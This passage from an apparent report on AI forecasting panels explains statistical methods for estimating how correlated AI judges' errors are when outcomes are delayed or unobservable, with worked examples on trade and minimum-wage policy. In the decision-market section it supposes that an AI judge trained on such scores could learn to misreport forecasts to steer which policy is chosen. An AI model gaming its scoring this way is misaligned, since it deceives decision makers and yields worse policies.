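In the invented example below, the target is π. Each judge's error has a shared part and an independent private part, each with variance 0.03, so the true correlation of their judgment errors is 0.5.

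| What the proxy's error contains | Measured covariance | Measured variance | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a perfect proxy) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Independent noise with variance 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Half of the judges' shared error | 0.0075 | 0.0375 | 0.20 |
| All of the judges' shared error | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| All of the shared error, plus independent noise of 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

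A proxy that contains all of the judges' shared error makes five judges look independent when they are equivalent to only 1.67 independent judges. It also halves each judge's measured error variance, so the panel seems more accurate and more diverse than it is.

The last row gives the correct answer only by coincidence. Its proxy is like a third judge, with the shared error and a private error of its own. Comparing two judges with a third cancels the shared error, so the measured correlation is always 0.5 if all three have equal private variances. If the shared variance were 0.27, the true correlation would be 0.9, but the measured one would still be 0.5. Using the average of all five judges as the proxy is no better, because the measured correlations then average −0.25 whatever the true correlation is.

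A good proxy can give a more accurate estimate of the correlation between judgment errors than the real outcome does. In this example, if outcome noise has a variance of 0.15, the correlation measured from real outcomes is 0.18/0.21, or 0.86. A market price with independent noise of variance 0.03 gives 0.67, which is much closer to the true 0.5.

If the ministry wants the signed-error correlation, it has to add the outcome noise back. Suppose the price P is the best probability at the time, and the judges' earlier forecasts could not improve it. Then adding the average of P(1 − P) to the measured covariance and to each variance gives the values to expect once the questions resolve. In the earlier example of 100 five-year questions with an ideal crowd, two judges' errors against the crowd each had a variance of 0.01 and no covariance on the first day. Adding 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 makes the covariance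 0.21 and each variance 0.22. The correlation is then 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95, which matches what the outcomes eventually produce.

Real prices probably don't quite meet that condition. In Alur and colleagues' larger test, an AI system's forecasts were less accurate than market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone, which suggests that the prices left out some information. The ministry can check this on resolved questions by testing whether the difference between the judges' forecasts and the price helps predict the price's error. A judge that copies the price would pass this test, and its error measured against the price would be zero, so the ministry also needs to know which judges can see the market.

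### Early indicators and the surrogate index

Someone has to convert a first-year employment figure into a forecast of the long-run outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this for experiments. The researcher first uses older data, which include both early indicators and the long-run outcome, to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the indicators. The researcher then applies the model to everyone in a new experiment for which only the early indicators exist. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the control group.

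Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment rates from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years, and the standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual long-run data. The estimate can be more precise because the index leaves out later ups and downs in employment unrelated to the training.

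The method rests on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out formally. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same background characteristics. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early indicators, so that if we already know someone's indicators and background, learning whether they had the training would not improve the prediction. The link between indicators and outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the experiment.

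The second assumption can fail in two ways, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). One is that the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the indicators miss. Suppose a tariff leads factories to hire in the first year, but other countries retaliate in the third. Employment goes up in the first year but is down in the sixth. Adding indicators such as export orders might help catch this.

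Adding indicators doesn't necessarily solve the other problem, a hidden cause that affects both early and late results. For example, regions with cheap energy may have strong factory employment every year. A good first year will then predict a good sixth year in the old data, but a job that a tariff creates in the first year may not last. Similarly, a change to an online business can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

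Converting the proxy into an estimate of the missing outcome can matter a great deal. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target directly from one to six months of revenue was not detectably better than the status quo.

The ministry could build an index for yes-or-no questions from past trade policies. If employment was higher after six years in 70% of the cases with a good first year and 40% of those with a bad one (these figures are invented), the proxy for a new policy would be 70% or 40%, depending on its first year. This proxy is reliable only if the past link between early hiring and later employment still holds. The AI judges learned about trade policy from much the same history, so they may share the proxy's mistakes.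 If automation has since weakened the link, the index and all five judges will be too high on the same questions, and the measured correlation will be too low.

### Correcting scores for a proxy's mistakes

Some proxies are yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities. For example, the ministry might ask economists for a verdict on each of its five-year questions after two years. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to score forecasts against such a verdict if its two error rates are known. Let e₁ be how often the verdict is no when the true answer is yes, and e₀ how often it is yes when the true answer is no.

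The aim is a corrected score that equals, on average, the score that the true outcome would have given. Write S₁ and S₀ for a forecast's Brier score if the outcome is yes or no, and C₁ and C₀ for its corrected score if the verdict is yes or no. The aim then amounts to two equations:

(1 − e₁)C₁ + e₁C₀ = S₁

e₀C₁ + (1 − e₀)C₀ = S₀

Solving them gives

C₁ = ((1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

C₀ = ((1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

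If the error rates add up to 1, a yes verdict is equally likely whatever the truth is, so the verdict contains no information about the truth and the formulas divide by zero.

Suppose e₁ is 20%, e₀ is 10%, and a judge forecasts 80%. Its Brier score would be 0.04 after a yes and 0.64 after a no. The corrected scores are −0.13 for a verdict of yes and 0.73 for a verdict of no. If the true answer is yes, the verdict is yes 80% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.13) + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.04, which matches the Brier score for a yes. A single corrected score can be negative and means little by itself.

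The same correction works for the covariance of two judges if S₁ and S₀ are replaced with the product of the judges' signed errors after a yes and after a no, respectively. The verdict's mistakes must be unrelated to the forecasts given the true answer, which is the same condition as for a proxy with independent noise.

### Estimating the error rates from the judges

Often nobody knows the proxy's error rates. Liu and Chen's second method uses one forecaster's report as the proxy for another's and estimates the error rates from the reports themselves. It assigns each question to three people. Apart from their reports, it needs only one fact about how common yes and no answers are across the whole set of questions.

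Agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy. If judges err independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, any two will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of questions. Someone who sees 18% disagreement can then infer an error rate of 10%, as long as the judges are right more often than wrong. When the error rates depend on whether the correct answer is yes or no, a third judge provides the extra information needed to estimate them.

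Working backwards like this requires the reports to be independent given the truth, as Liu and Chen assume. Suppose instead that the published evidence points the wrong way on 20% of questions, and each judge independently misreads the evidence 10% of the time. A judge is then wrong on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of questions. But two judges disagree only when exactly one of them has misread the evidence, which happens on 18% of questions, so the method would estimate the error rate at 10% rather than 26%.

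In this example, the judges are both wrong on 17% of questions, which corresponds to a phi coefficient of 0.53. If the ministry scores two of them against a third judge's verdicts and corrects using the estimated error rate of 10%, the share of questions on which both are wrong comes out at 1%, exactly what independent judges would produce. Using the true error rate of 26% gives an impossible share of −26%, because the third judge's mistakes are not independent of the other two judges' mistakes. A method that assumes independent errors therefore can't measure how correlated the errors are.

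Scores of this kind can still help find good forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested five ways of scoring people only against one another's forecasts, using 14 sets of human forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of the people with the best scores was more accurate than four other ways of combining forecasts without outcomes. The choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

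One of the five was a proxy scoring rule, which uses an estimate of the probability in place of the outcome. If the estimate is unbiased and its errors are independent of the forecasters' errors, everyone's expected squared error rises by the same amount, Var(u), so the ranking stays correct. The measured correlation is still too high, as in the second row of the table of proxy errors. The ministry's panel is also at most half the size of the crowds in this study, since Wang, Liu and Chen kept at least ten forecasters for each question.

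### Replication Markets

These methods suit scientific claims because checking a claim is expensive. In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a program called SCORE to rate the credibility of 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the two teams that asked crowds to predict which claims would replicate. Forecasters spent a week answering surveys, then traded for two weeks in prediction markets. The first round covered 300 claims and had 218 active traders.

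A claim replicates if a new study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. SCORE planned only about 100 replications with freshly collected data and 150 with existing data from another source, so most of the forecasts would never have an outcome to be scored against. Traders who can guess which claims will be tested have little reason to think about the others, a problem that the ministry's questions don't have.

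Liu and colleagues used two remedies, surrogate scoring and a decision market. Surrogate scoring pays people without waiting for a replication. A decision market combines prediction markets with a partly random rule for choosing which claims to test. If forecasts influence which claims get tested, traders might move prices to get their own best bets tested unless the choice is partly random.

In four earlier projects with 104 replications, prediction markets predicted 73% of the results correctly, and surveys did slightly worse. If the markets' error rate was 27% both for claims that replicate and for claims that don't, 1 − e₁ − e₀ is 0.46, and the correction makes the gap between a forecast's two possible scores 2.2 times as large. The corrected scores would therefore be much noisier than scores based on real replications. They would be right on average only if AI judges and human traders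 were misled by different claims, which may not be the case because both may rely on the same clues, such as small samples and surprising results.

The replication is also only a proxy for whether the claim is true, as Liu and colleagues note. A study large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time misses 10% of true claims, and these misses have little to do with what forecasters think. They are close to independent noise with a known error rate, which is the easiest kind to correct. But if a replication repeats a flaw in the original method, its errors may be correlated with the forecasters' errors, because the flaw may have misled them too.

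SCORE selected its replications as a stratified random sample, drawing claims at random within groups, so researchers can combine a proxy for every claim with real outcomes for a few. As an invented example, suppose the average product of two judges' errors, measured against market verdicts, is 0.10 across 3,000 claims. On 100 randomly chosen claims with replications, it is 0.11 against the market verdicts and 0.17 against the actual results. The proxy estimate is 0.06 too low on those 100 claims, so adding 0.06 to 0.10 gives a corrected estimate of 0.16 for all 3,000. This correction requires no assumption about why the proxy is wrong.

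The ministry can't do this with its five-year questions, because it has no way to settle a randomly chosen one early. It could do it with questions that can be answered by spending money rather than waiting, such as whether a published estimate of a tariff's effect would hold up on new data.

### Two imperfect reference measures

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far a proxy shares the judges' errors instead of assuming that it doesn't. The method needs at least two judges and two reference measures, which Sunkavalli calls anchors. For the ministry, these might be a market price and an expert panel's average forecast. The model is

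judge = t + c + private error

reference = t + λc + private error

Here t is the quantity everyone is trying to estimate, and c is an error common to all the judges. Each reference has its own λ, which is 0 if the reference contains none of the judges' common error and 1 if it contains all of it. The private errors are independent of one another and of t and c.

The analyst can observe four covariances without knowing t. Write K for the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ for the covariances between the judges' average and each reference, and P for the covariance between the two references. Under the model,

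K = Var(t) + Var(c)

M₁ = Var(t) + λ₁Var(c)

M₂ = Var(t) + λ₂Var(c)

P = Var(t) + λ₁λ₂Var(c)

These are four equations with four unknowns, and the solution for the first is

Var(t) = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

The rest follow by subtraction. In an invented example, K is 1.5, M₁ is 1.1, M₂ is 1.3 and P is 1.06. Then Var(t) is 0.16/0.16, or 1, Var(c) is 0.5, and λ is 0.2 for the first reference and 0.6 for the second. If each judge's forecasts have a total variance of 2, the error variance is 1, half of it is shared, and the error correlation is 0.5. An analyst who trusted the second reference completely would use M₂ as Var(t). The error variance would then be 0.7, of which 0.2 is shared, and the error correlation would be about 0.29 instead of 0.5.

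The formula's denominator equals Var(c)(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂), so it is zero if either λ is 1. A reference with λ = 1 is effectively another judge, and comparing the judges with it reveals nothing about their common error. With more than two references, the method still works if neither λ is 1 in at least one pair. Estimates also become unreliable when a λ is close to 1. In Sunkavalli's simulations, raising the correlation between one reference's error and the judges' common error from 0.98 to 0.99 made the estimate about 15 times more variable.

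Three tests check whether the model fits. Under the model, every pair of judges has the same covariance, so Test A checks whether covariance differs between pairs, which requires at least three judges. With three or more references, each pair of references should give the same Var(t), and Test B checks whether they do. Test C compares pairs of judges from the same model family with pairs from different families. If judges in a family share an extra error, calculating K only from pairs in different families removes the resulting bias.

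None of these tests can reliably detect an error that a shared prompt adds equally to all the judges. Such an error can make a contaminated reference look clean, and Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator at all on panels with a common prompt template. The ministry would have to give its judges different prompts, but then it would no longer know whether a difference between two judges comes from the model or the prompt.

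Test A rejected both real panels that Sunkavalli tried. In the first, three people had rated 431 stories. The test statistic was 0.589, and anything above 0.247 counted as a failure. In the second, six language models from six providers judged 499 answers to maths and science questions. The statistic was 0.175, against a limit of 0.064.

The second panel shows the effect of ignoring the test. Sunkavalli built three artificial references whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' common error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. After Sunkavalli rescaled each judge's scores, the estimates were 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, which at least put the references in the right order. But the rescaling used the correct answers, which an analyst in the ministry's position would not have, and the panel still failed Test A.

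The main fault in the language-model panel was that its judges were not equally sensitive to t. Under the model, a one-point rise in t raises every judge's score by one point on average, but for these six judges the rise was between 0.32 and 0.87. Forecasters will probably fail in the same way, since a cautious judge that moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants has a sensitivity of 0.5. No real panel has passed the test, so the method remains unproven outside simulations. Those simulations used far more data than the ministry will have. With 500 items, the 95% interval for a reference's error correlation was 0.24 wide on average.

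### What the forecasts alone can show

Without a proxy, the ministry has only the forecasts, and agreement among them can come from shared knowledge or shared error. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, try to estimate the share of items whose true answer is yes from language models' yes-or-no answers, allowing the models' mistakes to be related in any way. Without further assumptions, the data are compatible with any share from 0 to 100%, because the models might give the same pattern of answers whether the true answer is yes or no. Assuming that yes answers are at least as common when the true answer is yes doesn't help, because they could still be equally common in both cases.

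Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. Suppose a model says yes to a share w of all items, catches at least a share s of the true ones, and correctly rejects at least a share r of the false ones. Then the true share must lie between

(w + r − 1) / r and w / s

In Chen and colleagues' example, three language models labelled 1,000 texts as toxic or not, and experts had found 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the texts toxic, and its labels were correct for 79.5% of the toxic texts and 87.1% of the others. These results put the true share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding the answers of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow the range. Allowing for uncertainty in the accuracy figures widened it to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

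The range also depends on how the answers are stored. If the researchers had kept only the number of yes votes for each text, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, because they could not have given GPT-4's answers more weight than Claude 2's.

We can find similar limits for the error correlation. Take two judges with the same error rate e that disagree on 18% of questions, as in the example of misleading evidence. On every question where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates add up to 2e, so they are both wrong on e − 0.09 of all questions, and

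phi = 1 − 0.09 / (e(1 − e))

| Error rate of each judge | Both wrong | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 15% | 6% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 17% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 21% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 41% | 0.64 |

The error rate can't be below 9%, since one of the two judges is wrong on each of the 18% of questions where they disagree. The forecasts alone therefore allow any phi from −0.10 to 0.64. If the judges' estimated error rate on short-run questions is between 15% and 30%, and the ministry is willing to assume the same for long-run questions, the range shrinks to between 0.29 and 0.57. This assumption is weaker than those behind the other methods, and the ministry can use a wider range of error rates if it has doubts.

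### What a point estimate costs

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) gets a single estimate instead of a range by assuming more about how mistakes are related. Its method is for one model that answers the same question several times, so it doesn't apply directly to a panel of different models. The paper uses a beta-binomial latent class model, in which each item has some probability of getting a yes, and repeated answers are independent given that probability. The probabilities vary from item to item according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average probability differs between true and false items, but the correlation between repeated answers is the same for both.

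Two further conditions make the estimate unique. The model must say yes more often to true items than to false ones, and each item needs at least five answers. Four are not always enough. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two very different situations produce exactly the same pattern of counts from four answers:

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are true | 50% | 25% |
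| False items wrongly accepted | 15% | 38% |
| True items wrongly rejected | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between repeated answers | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth answer separates them, but only because of the assumed beta distribution.

Zhang and Martinez tested the beta-binomial model on 52,500 judgments, in which seven open models each gave ten answers per item under three prompts. On the easier of two sets of items, the correlation between repeated answers was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A simpler model that treats the answers as independent produced 95% intervals that never contained the true rate of wrongly accepted items. The beta-binomial model's intervals contained it in 19 of 21 cases, partly because they were very wide, averaging 53 percentage points compared with 4 for the simpler model.

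The estimates get worse as the correlation rises, which is when a correction matters most. In simulations with ten answers per item and a correlation of 0.75, the model's average estimate of the sum of the two error rates was 0.15, when the true value was 0.25, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time.

It can also give precise but wrong estimates. Suppose, as before, that the evidence points the wrong way on 20% of questions, and that one judge answers each question ten times, independently misreading the evidence 10% of the time. A beta-binomial model with a correlation of zero and an error rate of 10% fits these answers perfectly, but the true error rate is 26% and the true correlation between mistakes is 0.53. More answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because a true item with misleading evidence produces the same pattern of answers as a false item with accurate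 evidence.

A few known answers help far more. In the 35 cases where yes answers were more common for true items than for false ones, revealing the truth for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of true items from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Zhang and Martinez chose the revealed items to match the actual proportions of true and false ones, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would with a random sample. Even so, the ministry would probably learn more about its judges' shared errors from a few dozen resolved questions than from asking all five judges thousands more unresolved ones.

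## Policy questions where only one choice is ever observed

Even if the official count shows more manufacturing jobs in six years, it won't show whether the trade policy caused the increase, because a worldwide boom could raise employment whatever the ministry did. Measuring the policy's effect would require comparing actual employment with what it would have been without the policy, which nobody can observe.

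A minimum wage is a simpler example, because one region can raise it while its neighbours don't. Suppose a government is considering a 10% rise in one region. It could ask its AI judges three questions:

1. Will the region's minimum wage go up by 10% before next January?
2. If it does, how much will employment in the region grow over the following two years?
3. How much higher or lower will employment be after those two years than it would have been without the rise?

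The first question resolves like an ordinary forecasting question. The second resolves only if the rise goes ahead. The third never resolves by observation, so someone has to estimate the answer.

Subtracting a conditional forecast without the minimum wage rise from one with it can give the wrong answer to the third question, even if both forecasts are perfect. Suppose employment grows by 3% in a strong economy and 1% in a weak one, and the rise always lowers growth by half a percentage point. If governments raise the minimum wage only when the economy is strong, the correct forecasts are 2.5% with a rise and 1% without. The difference is +1.5 points, although the effect is −0.5. The question should therefore specify the same economic conditions in both cases.

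The forum post *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* reports forecasts by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok of figures for 2025 under a Harris and a Trump administration. All three models predicted better outcomes under Harris. Only the Trump forecasts can be compared with actual figures, so the models' agreement about the difference between the two administrations remains untested.

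### Whether a policy will go ahead

Questions about adoption are easy to score, but some are of little use for measuring shared errors. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. Some asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months. These almost always resolved no, because such institutions move slowly.

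When every outcome is no, the error correlation equals the correlation between the judges' opinions, as it did when only early yes answers had come in. Using verdicts instead doesn't solve this, because rare outcomes leave too few shared mistakes to count. A hundred such questions also mostly test whether a judge accounts for how slow institutions are. A judge that does will do well on nearly all of them, but its success doesn't show whether it misjudges how employers respond to higher wages.

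Across the full set of questions, the models shared a bias towards yes. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, roughly 8 to 13 points too high. Spiro found a similar bias in three other models. Some of the bias that Bosse and colleagues found may come from shared research, because their five forecasting set-ups relied on notes from only two models.

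News can also push judges towards yes. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, describe a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly predicted no. When given headlines reporting that such a rise was likely, it predicted yes. This is a single example, but five judges given the same headlines could easily make the same mistake.

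### Errors about the economy and errors about the policy

For questions about effects, a judge's error is the difference between two other errors:

effect error = error in the forecast with the policy − error in the forecast without it

The invented figures below are for employment growth over two years, in percent.

| | Without the rise | With the rise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True growth | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
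| Judge A's forecast | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Judge B's forecast | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| A's error | +2.0 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| B's error | +2.0 | +1.7 | −0.3 |

Both judges are far too optimistic about the economy, but this error cancels when we subtract. Their average estimate of the effect is −0.55, which is almost exactly right. The error from an unforeseen recession would cancel too, if the recession reduced employment equally with and without the rise.

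Across many policies, the correlation of level errors (errors about employment itself) can therefore differ greatly from the correlation of effect errors. Suppose each judge's error about the economy without the policy has a variance of 4, its effect error has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. The table compares two extreme panels of five judges.

| | Same error about the economy, independent effect errors | Independent errors about the economy, same effect error |
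|---|---|---|
| Level-error correlation with the policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effective number of judges for levels | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Effect-error correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of judges for effects | 5 | 1 |

A government that chose a panel by its record on employment forecasts would choose the second one, even though that panel is no better than a single judge for advice about the minimum wage.

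Some evidence suggests that skill at predicting individual answers doesn't carry over to estimating the effects of interventions. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models simulate the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' errors about individual answers were 7% larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors about the effects of the 11 interventions were more than twice as large. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10.

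Giving the models examples of similar people's answers brought their simulated answers closer to the real ones, but made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. All three models were small and are now old. Individual answers also vary in ways that no model could predict, which would weaken the relationship even for good forecasters. Li and Ji compare error sizes within each model, so their results don't show how strongly effect errors correlate across models.

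### When advice decides which policies get tested

A government that follows its panel's advice will only see the results of policies that the panel liked. Suppose each judge's effect error has a shared part and a private part with equal variances, so the true correlation is 0.5. If the government adopts the quarter of policies with the highest shared error, the shared part varies much less among the adopted policies than among all proposals. With a normal distribution, its variance falls to 24% of its original value, while the private part varies as much as before. The measured correlation is then

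0.24 / (0.24 + 1) = 0.19

and five judges look like 2.8 independent ones instead of 1.67. The judges haven't become less alike. Their average error was zero across all the proposals, but among the adopted ones it is 1.27 standard deviations of the shared part. The shared optimism has moved into the mean error, which a correlation leaves out, so the government should report both.

In practice, a government sees only the forecasts, not the shared error. Suppose the true effects of different policies also have a variance of 1, and the government adopts the quarter of them with the highest average forecast from five judges. The distortion is milder because some of those policies really are good. The measured correlation is 0.33, and the average error is 1.03.

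If adoption depended only on the panel's average forecast, the government can correct the measured correlation, because it still has the forecasts for the rejected policies. Here the average forecast has a variance of 2.2 across all proposals but only 0.53 among the adopted ones. Among the adopted policies, each judge's error rises by 0.55 for every point of the average forecast, and selection doesn't change this slope. The difference between the two variances, 1.67, times the square of the slope is about 0.50. Adding this to the measured covariance of 0.50 and the measured variance of 1.50 gives a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, so the true correlation is 0.5. The correction fails if ministers also rejected policies for other reasons related to the judges' errors.

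### Decision markets and proxy forecasting

When forecasts determine the choice, nobody can score the forecasts for options that the decision maker rejects, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. This can also give forecasters a reason to lie, so the decision market for scientific claims made its choices partly random.

Suppose the market gives the minimum-wage rise a 60% chance of success and a wage subsidy 20%. A forecaster knows that the first figure is right but that the subsidy's true chance is 50%. Honest forecasts would earn nothing, because the government would choose the rise, whose forecast needed no correction. If the forecaster instead reports a 40% chance for the rise, the government will choose the subsidy. The forecaster then earns the reward for correcting 20% to 50%, an expected improvement of 0.09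 in the Brier score, and the government gets the worse policy. An AI judge trained on such scores could learn to misreport in the same way.

The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of adoption and divide each forecast's score by the chance its option had. If an option with a 5% chance is adopted, the scores for forecasts about it are multiplied by 20. A forecast's expected reward then no longer depends on how likely its option was to be adopted. But the government must sometimes adopt a policy it expects to be worse, and the smaller it makes the chance of doing so, the more the rewards vary.

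Some randomness in which policies are adopted would also help measure the correlation. Suppose a government adopts the 25 of 100 proposals that its panel likes best, and one in ten of the rest by lottery. The lottery policies can represent all the rejected ones if each counts ten times. This removes the selection bias, but the roughly 32 adopted policies provide only about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones.

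Wang and Pfeiffer propose proxy forecasting so that decision makers don't have to deliberately adopt policies that look worse. The decision maker obtains a private signal about an option, and forecasters predict the signal instead of the outcome. For example, the government could commission a confidential survey of employers and ask the judges whether the results will be favourable. It can score the judges as soon as the survey is complete and then choose whichever policy looks best. If the government has no private signal, it can use one expert's assessment and give that expert a share of the benefits, or check two experts' reports against each other.

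In the simulations, the signal is right two-thirds of the time. A judge that gives the policy an 80% chance of success should therefore give a favourable signal a 60% chance (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3), and a judge that gives the policy 20% should give the signal 40%. Differences between judges shrink to a third of their size, so errors measured against the signal would be mostly noise. Simulated forecasters learned to use the scheme about as well as an ideal statistician with all of their information. But their signals were independent, whereas AI judges and employers may have read the same reports. If the signal shares the judges' errors, comparing the judges with it will hide those errors.

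### Estimating the effect

If the government wants to score forecasts of the effect itself, it has to decide whose estimate to accept. The table shows three ways to produce an estimate.

| Method | Application to the minimum wage | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A lottery decides which districts get the rise | Chance differences between districts |
| Staggered introduction | Researchers compare districts that get the rise early with those still waiting | Early and late districts may have been on different paths |
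| Observational study | Researchers compare a region that chose the rise with similar regions that didn't | The reasons for choosing it may also affect employment |

A trial is best for measuring correlation because its errors come from chance differences between districts, which are unrelated to the judges' forecasts. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a way to use language models' predictions to make a trial's estimate more precise without biasing it. A staggered introduction is almost as good if a lottery sets the order, but it can't measure long-run effects once every district has the rise. Observational studies are the riskiest because AI judges learned much of their economics from similar studies and may share their biases.

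Whichever method the government uses, any error in the estimated effect becomes part of every judge's measured error. Suppose one study puts the effect of the rise at −1.0 and another at +0.5. Judges that forecast about −0.3 are all about 0.7 too high by the first estimate and about 0.8 too low by the second. This shared error can make independent judges look correlated, as noise in any other proxy can. When experts dispute the effect, the government should therefore calculate the correlation separately with each estimate.

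A set of large trials would allow a better solution. Researchers can randomly split each trial into two halves and estimate the effect in each. They then score judge A against the first half and judge B against the second. Because the halves' chance errors are independent, they drop out of the average product of the two judges' errors. Scoring one judge against both halves gives the variance of its own errors. Splitting the trials doesn't remove mistakes that affect both halves, such as a survey that misses informal jobs.

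Even a randomised trial's result can depend on how researchers measure the outcome. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) re-examined a study of lessons meant to improve pupils' argumentative writing. The estimated effect was 0.44 when humans marked the writing and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models marked it. Every judge that had forecast 0.40 would be 0.04 too low by the human marks and at least 0.05 too high by any model's marks.

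### Revised figures and unclear rules

Statistical offices often revise their figures, which can change every judge's error at once. Wang and colleagues avoid this by tying questions to particular releases. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Later revisions to either figure can't change the answer.

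Questions that compare the future with today need the same care. Suppose the region has 500,000 jobs according to today's figures, and the statistical office later revises this to 490,000. If it reports 495,000 jobs in two years' time, employment will have fallen compared with the original figure but risen compared with the revised one. A judge that forecast an 80% chance of a rise has a signed error of +0.8 if the original figure is used and −0.2 if the revised one is, as does every other judge that said 80%. The ministry should therefore state which release it will use for both today's count of manufacturing jobs and the count in six years. It can also recalculate the correlation using revised figures to see whether the choice matters.

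Written rules can still be ambiguous. "Employment in the region" might mean jobs located there or residents with jobs, and judges that share the wrong reading will share an error unrelated to economics. Karkar and Chopra describe a case where news articles led a model to confuse MATS, an academic programme, with a trucking show with the same initials.

The people or systems that resolve questions also make mistakes. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had resolved automatically and found four wrong resolutions, two of them on questions that should have been voided. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection that the question depended on. Three AI resolvers were compared across the full set. The two with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. All three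 used the same model, so they may sometimes have agreed because they misread a question in the same way. A government that uses AI to resolve questions should choose a model that isn't on its panel.

### How well AI models predict effects

Recent studies of predicted effects report accuracy and bias, but no equivalent of the error correlations that Spiro found for forecasts of events.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun et al., 2025) asked 19 models to predict whether published economics and finance studies had found a positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant effect. On average, the models were right 78% of the time when the effect was positive and 64% when it was negative, but only 19% when it was insignificant. A panel of models could therefore agree that a minimum-wage rise will change employment when a study would find no clear change. Some of the predictions marked wrong may be right,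 since a small study can miss a real effect.

The models also relied too heavily on related studies. When they saw a study whose result differed from the one they had to predict, their accuracy fell by about 12 points, to 44%. If all five judges find the same well-known minimum-wage study from a very different labour market, they may all rely on it too heavily.

A follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models lean towards one side of economic debates. It used questions on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results; its opening example is the minimum wage. On average, 20 models were right 70% of the time when the evidence favoured the interventionist view and 60% when it favoured the market view. Seventeen of the models were more accurate in the first case.

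This suggests a bias that averaging might not remove, but it may be small. The interventionist answer was correct on 58% of these questions, and the models chose it in about 60% of the predictions that matched either view. A model that guessed the more common answer when unsure would also be more accurate on questions where the interventionist answer was correct. The accuracy gap was only 1 point on trade questions, and two Claude models leaned slightly the other way. Both studies also used published papers, which the models may have seen in training.

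*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides a better test because it uses results released after the models' stated training cutoffs. Six models forecast the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, from the studies' plans. The sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 21 most recent papers, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

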